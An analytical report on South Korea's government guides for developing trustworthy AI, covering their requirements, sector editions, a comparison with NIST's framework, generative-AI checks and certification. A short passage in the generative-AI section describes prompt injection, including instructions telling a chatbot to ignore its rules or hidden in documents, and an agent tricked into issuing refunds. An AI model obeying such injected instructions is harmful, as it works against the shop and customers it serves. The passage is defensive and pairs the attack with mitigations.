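# South Korea's sector guides to developing trustworthy AI, including the generative AI guide

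## What are the guides, and what do they ask of every developer?

The Guidebook for Development of Trustworthy AI (신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서) is a series of South Korean guides for people who build AI systems. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which makes the government's science and technology policy, publishes it with the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), which writes information technology standards and tests and certifies products against them. The series has a general edition for AI systems in any field and sector editions that each cover one field or one kind of service. The 2023 general edition contains 15 requirements, such as a risk management plan, and 67 verification items, which are specific questions developers answer about their own system.

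TTA is mainly a standards body. According to Lee and Kim's *TTA Artificial Intelligence Based Technology Project Group Standardization Trends and Strategy*, it adopts voluntary industry standards, called group standards, at two assemblies a year, and in October 2025 it had 8 technical committees and 56 project groups. Its Center for Trustworthy AI works on the guide and has two teams, one for policy and research and one for certification. TTA (2024) names Yejin Shin, a principal researcher there, as main editor of the general edition. Her team's manager, JoonHo Kwak, belongs to the international committee that writes AI standards for ISO and IEC, and the guide draws heavily on those standards.

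### Why MSIT and TTA wrote the guide

On 23 December 2020 MSIT and the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a state research institute, presented national AI ethics standards to a presidential committee. The standards contain three principles and ten requirements for everyone involved with AI, from public bodies to companies and users (MSIT, 2020). The ministry had released a draft in November and held a public hearing on 7 December.

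Weeks later, a chatbot called Iruda caused a scandal. Its developer, Scatter Lab, had given it the persona of a woman in her twenties. It made hateful remarks about sexual minorities and drew complaints about personal data. The joint ministries' *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략(안)* (2021), the government's trustworthy AI strategy of 13 May, lists Iruda and a deepfake video of Barack Obama among its reasons for action. The ministries defined trustworthiness as a core value for putting AI ethics into practice and winning users' acceptance. They listed its usual components as safety, explainability, transparency, robustness and fairness.

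MSIT and TTA issued the first general edition, *2022 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서(안)* (2022), as a draft. They began by arguing that existing principles were too abstract for engineers to know what to check in their work, and that developers needed a list concrete enough to apply without first working out a method. They had small and medium-sized firms particularly in mind, since such firms rarely have staff to devise their own tests.

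The draft is less clear about how much of the list a firm should use. In the introduction, MSIT and TTA wrote that developers who apply the items as they stand will achieve a minimum level of trustworthiness. In the preface, they told readers to choose the items that suit their working environment and purpose. A firm can leave out half the items and still follow the preface, so the draft doesn't settle which items the minimum requires.

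### How they derived the requirements

MSIT and TTA first divided an AI service into four components: the training data, the model and its algorithm, the surrounding software system, and the user interface. They then divided the life of a service into five stages: planning and design, data collection and processing, model development, system implementation, and operation and monitoring. Published life cycles usually have six to eight stages, but MSIT and TTA simplified those of the OECD and ISO/IEC. They noted that in practice a team may repeat the stages and follow them in almost any order.

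To choose the values, the drafters next compared the attributes of trustworthiness that the European Commission, the OECD, the engineering association IEEE and ISO/IEC had proposed. They found no agreed definition and asked Korean experts to help settle one. They then matched the result against the ten requirements of the 2020 ethics standards and kept the four that they thought engineers could address by technical means: respect for diversity, accountability, safety and transparency. Each requirement in the draft is labelled with one or more of these four.

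The drafters drew the requirements from policies, recommendations and standards, including the European Commission's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI, ISO/IEC documents on risk management, bias and the robustness of neural networks, and Google's guidebook on designing AI for people. They also went through two Korean checklists from 2021, one on personal data and one on AI in finance, and cut items that duplicated material elsewhere. Finally, a panel of company planners, project leaders, professors, state researchers and policy officials checked whether each item belonged under its requirement, whether a developer could use it on the job, and whether the items together covered the research broadly enough.

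All of those tests rest on expert opinion. In describing their method, the drafters mention no trial of the checks on a working product, and the panel they describe included nobody who spoke for users or people affected by AI decisions.

The ethics text behind the four labels now has a successor. On 21 August 2026 the government issued new national principles, the joint ministries' *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), under article 27 of the AI Basic Act, the framework law on AI in force since January 2026. Jeong (2026), in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정*, reported that they carry on from the 2020 standards and take account of new technology and the new law. They consist of three values and seven principles, including privacy protection, and are not binding. The ministries want ethics standards and guidelines for particular fields to build on them, and have announced a more detailed self-checklist that will partly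 overlap with the TTA guide.

### Editions and dates

The 2022 draft's introduction gives totals of 16 requirements and 59 verification items, but the draft's table lists only 14 requirements. *Guidelines for Development of Trustworthy AI*, an entry in the OECD's online catalogue of AI tools, attributes 15 requirements and 67 items to the 2022 guide, but those are the figures of the 2023 general edition.

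Between the 2022 and 2023 versions, MSIT and TTA added one requirement on governance and another on planning tests, and dropped one on confidence values, which are figures for how certain an output is. In 2022, developers had to supply a confidence value with any output that needed one and have a plan for low values. None of the 67 items in the 2023 version mentions confidence values. The closest is a question about human intervention when a decision has large effects and high uncertainty.

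The sector editions are harder to date. In the preface to the 2022 draft, which describes the technology as of November 2021, MSIT and TTA announced later versions for different services and products. In *국내 최초 인공지능 신뢰성 단체표준 제정* (2023), a client note on TTA's group standard for trustworthy AI, the law firm Shin & Kim counted three guides in 2022 and three in 2023. The firm gave no titles, and its phrase "by field" leaves unclear whether each year's three include the general edition.

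| Year | General edition | Guides in Shin & Kim's count |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Draft with 14 requirements and 59 items | 3, titles not given |
| 2023 | 15 requirements and 67 items | 3, titles not given |

Their count stops in December 2023, so it cannot date anything later. A year afterwards, TTA still used the 2023 general edition for its comparison with American guidance, which suggests that it had no newer one. We have not confirmed whether editions exist for hiring and policing. TTA started a certification service for manufacturing AI in August 2026 (Hong, 2026, *TTA, 제조 특화 AX 인증 서비스 시행*), but this did not add an edition to the series.

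### The 15 requirements

Each requirement breaks down into questions, and each question into verification items. For example, requirement 06 contains question 06-1, which contains items 06-1a, 06-1b and 06-1c. In the 2022 draft, every question has boxes beside it for yes, no and not applicable. The table below lists the requirements of the 2023 general edition and the number of items under each. Its stages follow the 2022 draft, with the two new requirements placed under planning.

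| Stage | Requirement | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 01 Risk management plan | 2 |
| | 02 AI governance | 5 |
| | 03 Plan for testing trustworthiness | 4 |
| Data | 04 Detailed information about data | 6 |
| | 05 Inspection of abnormal data | 3 |
| | 06 Removal of bias in training data | 10 |
| Model | 07 Security and compatibility of open-source libraries | 3 |
| | 08 Removal of bias in the model | 2 |
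| | 09 Defences against attacks on the model | 2 |
| | 10 Explanation of the model and its results | 5 |
| System | 11 Removal of bias in implementation | 2 |
| | 12 Safe mode and notification of problems | 6 |
| | 13 Explanations that users understand | 6 |
| Operation | 14 Traceability and history of changes | 8 |
| | 15 Scope of the service and disclosure of AI | 3 |

In planning, the developer first identifies what could go wrong over the life of the system, estimates how far the effects would spread, and prepares countermeasures. The 2022 draft takes its procedure from the ISO standard on risk management: identify, analyse, evaluate and treat each risk, then repeat at every stage. For governance, the firm writes internal rules, forms a trained group to apply them, and has someone oversee compliance. More unusually, the group also considers whether the firm could improve, merge or retire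 little-used systems instead of building a new one. For the test plan, the team chooses an environment close to real operation, obtains a simulator if it needs one, agrees on what output to expect, and gathers users to judge whether they can follow the system's explanations.

Much of the work on data is record-keeping. Developers describe the data before and after cleaning and record where they came from. They also train the people who label the data, look for outliers, and prepare for two kinds of attack. In a poisoning attack, someone slips manipulated examples into the training data. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so slightly that a person would not notice, yet the model gets it wrong. The 2022 draft lets a team that starts from a pre-trained model keep its checks for data errors to a minimum, because errors in the additional data may then matter less. This exception assumes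 that the original model is of good quality.

During model development, the team confirms that each open-source library is still active, that its licence permits the use, and that it has no known weaknesses. It chooses a technique for reducing bias and a metric for tracking it afterwards. It defends the model against evasion and extraction attacks; in an extraction attack, the attacker reconstructs a model by querying it. The team considers using explainable AI techniques, which show which inputs drove a result, if they suit the model. Otherwise, it finds another way to justify the output.

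The system stage covers how users interact with the model. The developer checks the source code and interface for bias, writes a policy for failures and attacks, and sets up alerts for discrimination and poor performance. Explanations should avoid jargon and appear where users need them, and the developer surveys users about their experience. In operation, the team keeps logs so that it can trace decisions, tracks versions of the data, and re-evaluates the model when new data arrive. It also tells users the purpose and limits of the service, and that they are dealing with an AI.

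### Requirement 06, item by item

Bias in training data takes up ten items, more than any other subject. A team building software that estimates a person's age from a photograph, for example, would use them to work through four questions. The reasons behind these questions come from the 2022 draft, where the same requirement is number 04.

The first question is about data collection. The team takes measures against human bias (06-1a), uses different kinds of device to vary the data (06-1b), and checks whether the hardware has introduced bias (06-1c). People who gather photographs may favour their own group without noticing, and clear collection rules and a varied set of reviewers can correct for that. A camera determines the colour, brightness and resolution of its pictures, so if every picture comes from one poor camera, the age or race of the people in them may be hard to make out.

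The team then turns to features, the properties of the data from which the model learns. It analyses which of them are protected attributes (06-2a), such as gender or race, and reduces the influence of features that could create bias (06-2b). The draft compares three lists of protected attributes. The ISO/IEC list includes income, education, height and weight, IBM's includes marital status and address, and Google's includes religion. Under item 06-2c, the team also checks whether it has removed too many features. This check is sensible because deleting race from a dataset does little if addresses still reveal it, and without the attribute a team may be unable to calculate the measure of bias it needs for requirement 08.

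For labelling, the team writes standards and gives them to the labellers (06-3a), and it tries to recruit a diverse group of labellers (06-3b) and reviewers (06-3c). People guess ages differently, and a model trained on labels from a uniform group would learn that group's habits. The last question has a single item, on sampling (06-4a). A common method is stratified sampling, in which the team divides the population into non-overlapping groups, here perhaps age bands, and draws from each.

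The ten items are worded without numbers. Each team decides how many devices are enough and what counts as an effort to recruit, so two firms could tick the same boxes after doing very different amounts of work. The 2022 draft also lets developers check a sample when examining all the data is unrealistic, as with very large AI models.

### Comparison with the American framework

In December 2024 TTA published a comparison of its 2023 general edition with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework has 72 subcategories under four functions, which are govern, map, measure and manage. TTA consulted NIST on the comparison and matched each document against the other.

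Four of the 67 Korean items have no counterpart in the NIST framework. They cover plotting the distribution of training data to spot errors, using different devices, removing too many features, and bias that comes from the user interface. All four involve working directly with the data or the code. The Korean items are more specific than NIST's elsewhere too. For example, TTA matched eleven of them to a single NIST subcategory on explaining and documenting the model.

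Conversely, 19 of the 72 NIST subcategories have no Korean match, and many of these concern management decisions. Under the NIST framework, an organisation determines its risk tolerance (how much risk it will accept), keeps an inventory of its AI systems, plans how to decommission them safely, and decides whether development or deployment should go ahead. A developer following the Korean list finds and reduces risks, but the list has no item for deciding whether the remaining risk is too high. The 2022 draft includes scrapping a system after a fatal problem among its operation-stage activities, but no 2023 verification item covers this. The Korean list also omits environmental impact, the documentation of test sets and the monitoring of pre-trained models.

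These counts depend on how strictly TTA judged a match. It was generous on privacy, matching NIST's subcategory on privacy risk with two items about protected attributes, which deal with discrimination and would not lead a developer to look for leaks of personal data. None of the 67 items mentions privacy or personal data by name, although Iruda had been a privacy scandal too. TTA was stricter on monitoring after release. It found no equivalent for NIST's subcategory on post-deployment monitoring plans, even though its own guide has developers collect logs, watch for poor performance and alert the operator.

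## How do the healthcare, autonomous driving and public-service guides change the general requirements?

MSIT and TTA published sector editions for healthcare, autonomous driving and public services in 2023. They listed three more for 2024, on hiring, smart policing and services based on generative AI. Both lists come from the preface to the hiring edition, MSIT and TTA's *2024 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서* (2024). The three 2023 titles match Shin & Kim's count for that year if the firm left out the general edition.

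We did not find the texts of the three 2023 editions or the policing edition, or an official description of what any of them contain. We therefore can't confirm which systems they cover, whom the drafters consulted, how many items they contain or which sector laws they cite.

The hiring edition is the best evidence of how MSIT and TTA adapt the general requirements to a specific field. They based it on the requirements of a 2024 guide, which suggests that the general edition was revised after 2023. However, TTA still used the 2023 version for its comparison with NIST that December.

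### The hiring edition

Employers use AI to screen applications, schedule and assess interviews, and answer candidates' questions. According to MSIT and TTA, more than 700 companies had adopted such tools. The tools detect copied text in applications, and in video interviews they analyse a candidate's expression, gestures, voice and answers. They can also filter too strictly, and might reject capable nurses for lacking customer service experience or capable repair technicians for lacking programming experience.

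The drafters worked with academics, practitioners and companies that specialise in interview assessment and hiring AI, who helped them prepare case studies. They wrote the guide for data scientists, model developers, recruiters and career counsellors. Neither list includes job seekers, although fair treatment of applicants was one of the drafters' aims.

The checklist has 15 requirements and 69 items, two more than the 2023 general edition. Traceability moves from requirement 14 to requirement 04, and the old requirements 04 to 13 each move down one place. The table shows the main changes in content.

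| Subject | 2023 general edition | 2024 hiring edition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Two items: identify risks, then reduce them and confirm the effect | Four items: the second step becomes two, and the team also looks for risks that make AI hard to apply |
| Comparison with older systems | Could the firm improve, merge or retire little-used systems instead? | What would the new system improve over existing ones with the same purpose? |
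| Bias from hardware | One item | No item |
| Attacks on the model | Defences against extraction and evasion | Identify possible adversarial examples for each type of data, and defend by optimising the model |
| Disclosure | Tell users that they are interacting with an AI | State where in the service users interact with AI, and explain who makes the final decision |

None of the 69 items mentions applicants, recruiters, résumés or interviews, so the maker of a medical device could use the same list unchanged. Anything specific to hiring must be in the guidance under the items, which fills almost 100 pages. The generic wording also suggests that the changes in the table came from the revised general edition and had little to do with hiring.

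Some of them still matter to job applicants. A rejected candidate may want to know whether a recruiter or a program made the decision, and under item 15-2b the developer explains this. The new risk item, 01-1b, partly fills the 2023 list's gap on unacceptable risk, because a team that looks for risks that make AI hard to apply might conclude that it shouldn't use AI for the task. But the hiring list still has no item for deciding whether to go ahead.

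Omitting the hardware item is harder to defend. If software scores faces and voices, a candidate with a poor webcam or microphone could get a lower score for reasons unrelated to the job. The question that the item would fall under still refers to physical causes of bias, but the only remaining item on them is about using several devices to collect data.

MSIT and TTA also surveyed law and policy on hiring, covering the EU's treatment of recruitment as high-risk, its data protection regulation, an Illinois law on AI in video interviews, and American guidelines on equal treatment regardless of race, sex and age. Their table of policies includes no Korean employment law, and its only Korean entry is the privacy regulator's guidance. The table also lists the AI Bill of Rights under the EU, although the White House published it. Developers would do well to check these references before relying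 on them.

### Healthcare and the missing privacy checks

*Requirements for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and its Application in Healthcare* (2023), a review in *Healthcare Informatics Research*, divides the requirements for trustworthy medical AI into explainability, fairness, privacy protection and robustness. Comparing the general list with these four is one way to judge how well it suits medicine. According to the review, medical AI was not yet in active clinical use and would have to be reliable before it could spread.

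Explainability, fairness and robustness fit three of MSIT and TTA's own requirement labels, namely transparency, respect for diversity and safety. Privacy has no label of its own. The hiring edition lists it as a keyword under safety and refers readers to a self-checklist that the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, issued in May 2021. According to the preface, the guide covers technical measures, and developers should consult other agencies' guides on legal matters such as personal data and copyright.

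This division of work probably explains why none of the 67 items in the 2023 general edition mentions privacy. The omission is a little surprising because the hiring edition's introduction presents Iruda, the chatbot from the 2021 scandal, as the leading case under Korea's privacy law. The introduction draws two lessons from the case, both of which a developer could check: companies must carefully pseudonymise free text such as chat messages, and they may make only limited use of personal data collected without consent.

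If the healthcare edition follows the same division, the maker of a diagnostic tool could complete every item without testing whether the model reveals patients' records. Two separate checklists also make it easier to miss conflicts between them. MSIT and TTA warn that too much transparency can create privacy problems. For example, a tool that explained a diagnosis by showing similar scans from earlier patients might help the doctor but expose those patients.

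### Five items in three fields

Five items from the general edition show how much the field matters: simulators, data from different devices, protected attributes, human intervention and the characteristics of users. The hiring edition keeps all five, and the only visible change is from "heterogeneous" devices to "several" devices. The examples in the table below are our own, not taken from the sector editions.

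| Item in the 2023 general edition | Tool that reads medical scans | Self-driving car | System that decides benefit claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03-1b: simulator, if the system needs virtual testing | Often unnecessary, since the team can test on stored scans | Virtual roads for events too dangerous to stage, such as a child running into traffic | A copy of the system that processes past claims |
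| 06-1b: data from different devices | Scanners of several makes, from several hospitals | Several models of camera and other sensors | Little to check, as most data come from forms and registers |
| 06-2a: choice of protected attributes | Sex and age, which may also help with diagnosis | Age, skin colour or wheelchair use of pedestrians | Disability or age, which may also decide who qualifies |
| 12-1c: human intervention | A doctor reviews the scan before treatment | A driver takes over, if there is time | An official reviews a refusal before it takes effect |
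| 13-1a: user characteristics | Specialist knowledge of the doctor | Attention and eyesight of the driver | Age, disability and command of Korean of the claimant |

The fields differ most in how people can intervene. A doctor can recheck a scan, and an official can usually delay a refusal by a day. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres every second, so a driver who has stopped watching the road may take over too late. In their general framework, MSIT and TTA ask developers to check whether a malfunctioning system alerts people or hands over control. For a car, the developer would also have to show that the handover gives the driver enough time, or that the car can stop safely on its own.

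Protected attributes raise a different difficulty because some systems may need them. A team building a hiring model might simply leave out the applicant's age, but leaving out a patient's age could make a medical tool's diagnoses worse, and a benefits system can't ignore disability if the law makes it a condition of the payment. In the medical and benefits cases, the team would have to keep the attribute and compare error rates between groups. It would also have to decide what counts as a fair result, and international standards offer little help with that. MSIT and TTA point out that the ISO/IEC report on bias leaves fairness undefined because people understand it differently depending on their culture, generation, region and politics.

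Many of the people autonomous driving puts at risk are not users. Pedestrians never see the car's interface, so an analysis of user characteristics under item 13-1a would not cover them. A driving edition that kept the general wording would need to cover pedestrians in its guidance or under another item, such as the analysis of risks.

Some items hardly apply in some fields, and the hiring checklist has a "not applicable" box for these. Ticking it is reasonable for a benefits office with no cameras or scanners, but a firm could also tick it to avoid an awkward question. The guidance therefore needs to explain when an item does not apply and what a good answer looks like when it does.

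Judging by the hiring edition, MSIT and TTA adapt the guide to a field mainly by adding guidance and cases, and leave the checks almost unchanged. The 2023 editions may well do the same, since the drafters describe their framework as suitable for both the general edition and other industries. But this is an inference from one edition, and there are good reasons to add checks for driving in particular, such as one on how long a driver needs to take over.

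### A separate standard for public services

On 24 November 2026 the Ministry of the Interior and Safety announced another set of checks for public bodies, a guideline on how public AI services should communicate with people. The ministry planned to send it to central ministries, local governments and other public institutions the next day. Han (2026) reported in *AI가 안내하고 국민이 선택한다…행안부, 공공 AI 서비스 기준 마련* that the guideline applies first to conversational services, such as chatbots that help people with administrative requests.

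The guideline has 29 design criteria. Six set the AI's role, attitude and tone, and 23 cover five stages of use, from entering the service to correcting the result. Under these criteria, the ministry lists 99 detailed requirements (80 mandatory and 19 recommended) and 148 checks. The checks cover only the user's side of the service, yet there are more than twice as many of them as there are items in the 2023 general edition. The ministry also provides sample instructions for the AI and examples of finished screens.

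In one example, a person wants to compare housing support schemes for young people. The service first explains why it needs the person's place of residence, and the person chooses whether to give it. It then shows who qualifies, what each scheme offers and the conditions for applying, with sources. The person can change the search criteria and see new results.

Under both the general edition and the ministry's guideline, developers tell users that they are dealing with an AI, describe what the service can do and avoid difficult terms. The ministry's guideline also requires the AI to identify itself at the start of the conversation. It gives users more control by letting people who don't want to use the AI ask a human adviser for help or use the service in another way. Under the TTA guide, the developer considers whether a decision needs human intervention.

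The guideline is much narrower in other respects. Its criteria, as Han describes them, concern the conversation and the screens, so an agency would still need something like the TTA guide to check the training data, look for bias in the model or prepare for attacks. The accessibility criteria are also unfinished, and the ministry plans to add standards for button descriptions and keyboard use by February 2027. It plans to cover AI agents that act on their own later.

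The guideline also does not initially cover systems that decide benefit claims without a conversation. A claimant could therefore get more protection when asking a chatbot about a benefit than when another system decides whether to pay it. Systems that make such decisions may become more common. In the hiring edition, MSIT and TTA wrote that public bodies were adopting AI faster as lawmakers strengthened its role in public decisions, citing the General Act on Public Administration of 2021 and the Electronic Government Act of 2022.

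## What does the generative AI guide add?

MSIT and TTA's list of guides for 2024 includes an edition on services based on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. We haven't confirmed its exact title, publication date or contents, so we can't say which of the general checks it changes. The word "services" suggests that it is meant for firms that build products on generative models, but it may also be meant for firms that train those models.

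In December 2024, TTA said its policy and research team was studying test frameworks for generative AI, ways to manage the risks of general-purpose AI, and watermarks for synthetic content. The 2023 general edition has no item on watermarks. Its 67 items also show where a generative AI edition would need different checks, and other Korean work suggests what those checks might be.

### Where the general checks fit poorly

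The general list is based on a draft written before ChatGPT. Many of its items suit systems that classify or predict, such as the age-estimating software in the earlier example. Such a system gives one answer, and the developer can count how often it is right.

Generated content is harder to score, and Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025) give several reasons in *A Study on the Framework for Evaluating the Ethics and Trustworthiness*. People may disagree about which of two replies is better, and the answer often depends on the context. Text, images and sound need different measures. A high accuracy score also doesn't rule out bias or copyright infringement.

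Question 06-3 is about labelling. For the age estimator, labellers write an age beside each photograph. A large language model learns mostly from unlabelled text, so there is little to check until people rate the model's replies or write better ones. The raters' backgrounds still matter, because raters from one group may teach the model that group's idea of a polite answer, but their instructions have to explain how to judge a reply, since there is no single correct label.

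Protected attributes (06-2a) are harder to find and remove in free text than in a table with a column for sex or age, because they are scattered through names, pronouns and descriptions. The indicators of bias (08-1b) also need to change. The developer of a classifier can compare error rates between groups. For a chatbot, the developer could send the same request under names typical of different groups and compare how helpful the replies are, which takes more human judgement.

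Item 10-1a covers explaining results with explainable AI techniques. A heat map can show which parts of a photograph led to an age estimate. But a chatbot's reply may contain hundreds of words, each dependent on those before it, and a map for every word would help few customers. Customers would probably learn more from a link to the document behind the answer. Item 10-1b allows for such an alternative.

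Developers also agree on the expected output before they test a system (03-2a). For generated text, they would have to agree on what a good reply contains and what it must never contain.

The general list has no item on the type of system the developer is building. The NIST framework covers this in subcategory MAP 2.1, on the tasks a system will support and the methods used for them. Its examples are classifiers, generative models and recommenders. TTA found no equivalent among its own items. A developer would probably name the type of model in the documentation for item 10-2a, but the list doesn't connect this information to the other checks. If the drafters put an item on system type at the start, they could mark which later items apply to each type. At present, a chatbot's developer has to decide alone whether to reinterpret an item or tick "not applicable".

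### Checks for generated content

Jeong and colleagues at the Korean IT company Samsung SDS propose 18 indicators for generative AI. Nine are established, such as fairness and accuracy. The other nine include protecting copyright, tracing sources and managing hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. The table compares some of their proposals with the closest items in the 2023 general edition. We chose the matches ourselves, as Jeong and colleagues don't discuss the TTA guide.

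| Problem | Closest general items | What Jeong and colleagues would measure | How they would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False output | Explain the limits of the service (15-1b) | How often the system invents facts | Fact-checking by experts, benchmark questions |
| Harmful content | Notification process for ethical issues (12-2a) | Ability to prevent violent, hateful, pornographic or illegal content | Deliberate attempts to provoke it, tests of filters |
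| Copyright | Provenance of datasets (04-2), licences of open-source libraries (07-2a) | Whether the output infringes creators' rights | Plagiarism detection, licence tracking, disclosure of training sources |
| Personal data | None by name | Leaks from training data or output | Audits, data-flow analysis, penetration tests |
| Manipulated prompts | Defences against evasion (09-2a), system security (12-1b) | Resistance to malicious input | Simulated attacks, stress tests |
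| Unlabelled AI output | Tell users that they are interacting with an AI (15-2a) | Whether users can tell AI content from human work | Surveys, recognition tests |
| Unstable output | Re-evaluate the model when new data arrive (14-2e) | Whether the same input gives similar results | Repeated tests |

Some of these matches are weak. An evasion attack might change a few pixels in an image, but in prompt injection an attacker writes new instructions in ordinary language, such as telling a chatbot to ignore its rules, or hides them in a document the system will read. A model that handles altered pixels well could still follow those instructions.

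The general item on disclosure is also too narrow for generated content. It protects people using the service, but someone who later receives a realistic picture made with the service would see no notice. Testing whether people can recognise AI content shows how serious the problem is, but the developer still needs a way to mark the content, such as the watermarks that TTA was studying.

It isn't yet clear how well the proposed indicators work. Jeong and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on ten of the 18 indicators over two weeks from 19 September 2025. They prepared 300 prompts, and four AI experts scored the replies from one to five without knowing which chatbot had written them. The team held back the scores for a later journal article, so the paper doesn't show whether the experts agreed with each other or whether the indicators separated good systems from bad ones.

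At least one of the model answers is doubtful. When a user asks about something that happened yesterday, the chatbot is supposed to reply that it has no real-time information. A chatbot that searched the web and answered correctly would lose points, even though the team describes Gemini as strong in real-time search. The team also warns that small firms may lack the experts, time and money for a full assessment, so an edition they could use would probably need fewer tests.

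### Example: a chatbot built on another company's model

Suppose an online shop builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's language model. The shop writes the chatbot's instructions and supplies its product pages and refund policy. It can't inspect the model's training data or change the model.

| Who can answer | Checks |
|---|---|
| The shop alone | Purpose and limits of the service (15-1), disclosure of AI (15-2a), plan for failures (12-1a), transfer to a human (12-1c), logs of conversations (14-1b), false answers about the shop's own products |
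| The shop in part, by testing the model from outside | Bias in replies (08-1b), harmful content, manipulated prompts, leaks of personal data |
| Only the supplier | Provenance of the original training data (04-2a), protection of that data against poisoning (05-2a), labelling (06-3), rights to copyrighted training material |

False answers are probably the shop's most pressing problem, and it can measure them without help. Suppose it asks the chatbot 200 questions about refunds and deliveries. The chatbot answers 186 correctly, invents eight answers and admits six times that it doesn't know. Its 93% accuracy and 4% hallucination rate each earn four points out of five on Jeong and colleagues' scale. But if customers ask 10,000 such questions a month, about 400 questions will get an invented answer. The shop has to decide whether that is acceptable, and it may prefer to send all refund questions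 to a person.

In the middle row of the table, the shop's tests can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. Even if 50 attempts to extract personal data fail, the 51st may still succeed. The supplier knows what went into the model and can say whether it removed personal data before training.

For the last row, the shop depends on what the supplier will tell it. If the supplier refuses to answer a question, none of the checklist's boxes (yes, no or not applicable) fits. "Not applicable" would be wrong because the training data affect the shop's customers whoever collected them. An edition for firms like this one could add a box for information the supplier hasn't provided and recommend that firms ask for that information before signing a contract.

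The supplier may also update the model after the launch, which can change the chatbot's answers even when the shop's own data stay the same. Item 14-2e has developers re-evaluate the model when they collect new data, and the general list has no check on monitoring pre-trained models, so the shop could follow the list and never retest. Jeong and colleagues include consistency between model versions among their new indicators, and the shop could check this by repeating its 200 questions after each update. The shop would also need the supplier to notify it of updates, or to let it keep the old version until it has finished testing.

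### The 2025 guidelines on users and personal data

Two other public bodies issued guidelines on generative AI in 2025. In February, the Korea Communications Commission, the broadcasting and communications regulator, published one on protecting users. Asia Business Daily reported that the commission's research team of AI experts and staff from the Korea Information Society Development Institute reviewed past cases of harm. Deepfakes, sexual crime material and discrimination were among the reasons for the work.

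The user-protection guideline covers six areas:

- protecting users' personality rights, such as control over their own image
- telling users how the service reaches its results
- respecting diversity
- managing how the service collects and uses input data
- taking responsibility for problems that generated content causes
- distributing generated content responsibly

An appendix gives examples from existing services, and it is longer than the guideline itself.

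The Personal Information Protection Commission issued its guideline on 6 August. According to Shin & Kim, the commission divides work on generative AI into four phases: setting the objective, planning the strategy, training and developing the AI, and deploying and managing the system. In the first phase, according to Shin & Kim's Korean summary, developers define the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and find a legal basis for processing personal data. The general TTA list has an item on expected user errors (12-1d) but none on deliberate misuse by users, though a team might identify such misuse as a risk under item 01-1a.

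Companies also need a legal basis to use personal data that anyone can find online. Asia Business Daily's *Guidelines for the Processing of Personal Information for Generative AI Development* reported the commission's warning that indiscriminate scraping of public data could infringe people's rights. Companies may, however, improve their AI services with personal data they collected on the basis of consent, a contract or legitimate interests.

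The shop in the example would need all three kinds of guidance. The privacy guideline would help it decide whether the supplier may train a model on customers' messages. The user-protection guideline is more relevant when a customer complains about a harmful reply. Neither replaces the technical checks in the TTA guide, such as those on open-source libraries or version history.

### Agents and TTA's security group

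An AI agent carries out tasks through other software. The shop's chatbot would become an agent if it could issue refunds as well as explain them. Whether the generative AI edition covers agents is unconfirmed. The general edition has no specific check for them, since none of its 67 items mentions the tools a system may use or the actions it may take without approval. The closest item is 12-1c, on human intervention.

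Manipulated prompts are more dangerous when a shop uses an agent that can issue refunds, because a customer who tricks it gets money rather than the false promise a chatbot would give. The shop could reduce the risk by capping the agent's refunds, having an employee approve larger ones, and logging each action so that staff can reverse it.

TTA has set up a project group, PG507, to write standards for AI security. According to DigitalToday's *TTA sets up dedicated project group for AI security standardisation*, the group will work on the security of AI systems, privacy protection, security evaluation, generative AI and agentic AI. It plans to address model theft, prompt injection and adversarial attacks, as well as AI laws in different countries. DigitalToday gave no dates for the standards and no details of the checks they will contain.

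Developers can already get some help with security from the government. In July 2026, MSIT and the Korea Internet & Security Agency published a manual on responding to AI security threats and a guide to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Bang (2026) reported in *"AI 보안위협 이렇게 대응하세요"* that the two bodies wanted to improve security checks in practice.

An agent can also cause harm when nobody attacks it, for example by misreading the refund policy and paying the wrong customer. On 5 November 2026, experts at a forum held by Korea's AI industry association called for criteria to verify agents and assign responsibility after accidents. In *AI 에이전트, 신뢰성 검증·사고 책임 기준 마련해야*, Park (2026) reported their concern that companies were using more agents before anyone had settled who should control them and who should be responsible for the damage.

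## How are the guides used, and do they bind anyone?

Developers follow the guides voluntarily. In 2022 MSIT and TTA told readers to choose the items that suited their work, and in 2026 the ministry still described the items as steps developers take voluntarily. However, TTA has turned the 15 requirements into a standard, and the ministry draws on the guide to explain what the AI Basic Act requires of companies.

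### The 2023 group standard

TTA's group standard dates from 6 December 2023, and Shin & Kim describe it as Korea's first on trustworthy AI. It contains the same 15 requirements as the guides. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but any company that claims to meet it must meet all 15 requirements.

The drafters had in mind a bill on the AI industry that the National Assembly was then debating, which included a category for high-risk AI. According to Shin & Kim, the drafters made every requirement mandatory with such systems in view.

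The guides' life cycle ends with operation and monitoring, while the standard's also includes continuous validation, re-evaluation and retirement. The standard's twelve characteristics of trustworthy AI include privacy, and its six groups of stakeholders include the people an AI system affects. But none of the 15 requirements has privacy, retirement or affected people in its title, so these ideas may have little influence on what a company checks.

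The standard moved traceability up to fourth place before the 2024 hiring edition did. The later guides therefore probably follow the standard's order, although TTA had based the standard on the earlier guides.

MSIT and TTA also announced plans for versions for particular sectors and a standard procedure for verifying the requirements. The procedure would help assessors judge the many items that have no thresholds. It is unclear whether TTA has adopted either.

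### Consulting and certification

TTA and the ministry also offer companies consulting on trustworthy AI, and TTA runs a certification scheme, Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT). Yun (2026), in *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI ‘Mideum K 2.5 Pro’*, describes CAT as a private, self-regulatory scheme that covers AI governance and trustworthiness.

According to Yun's article, the telecommunications company KT announced in July 2026 that its language model Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro had obtained version 2.0 of the certificate. KT sells the 32-billion-parameter model to businesses for automation, customer service and internal work. An earlier model in the series, Mi:dm K 2.0 Base, already had a certificate. The article gives no test criteria or results for the certification. It does give benchmark results, including a task completion rate of about 87%, but these measure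 the model's capability, not whether it treats customers fairly or protects their data.

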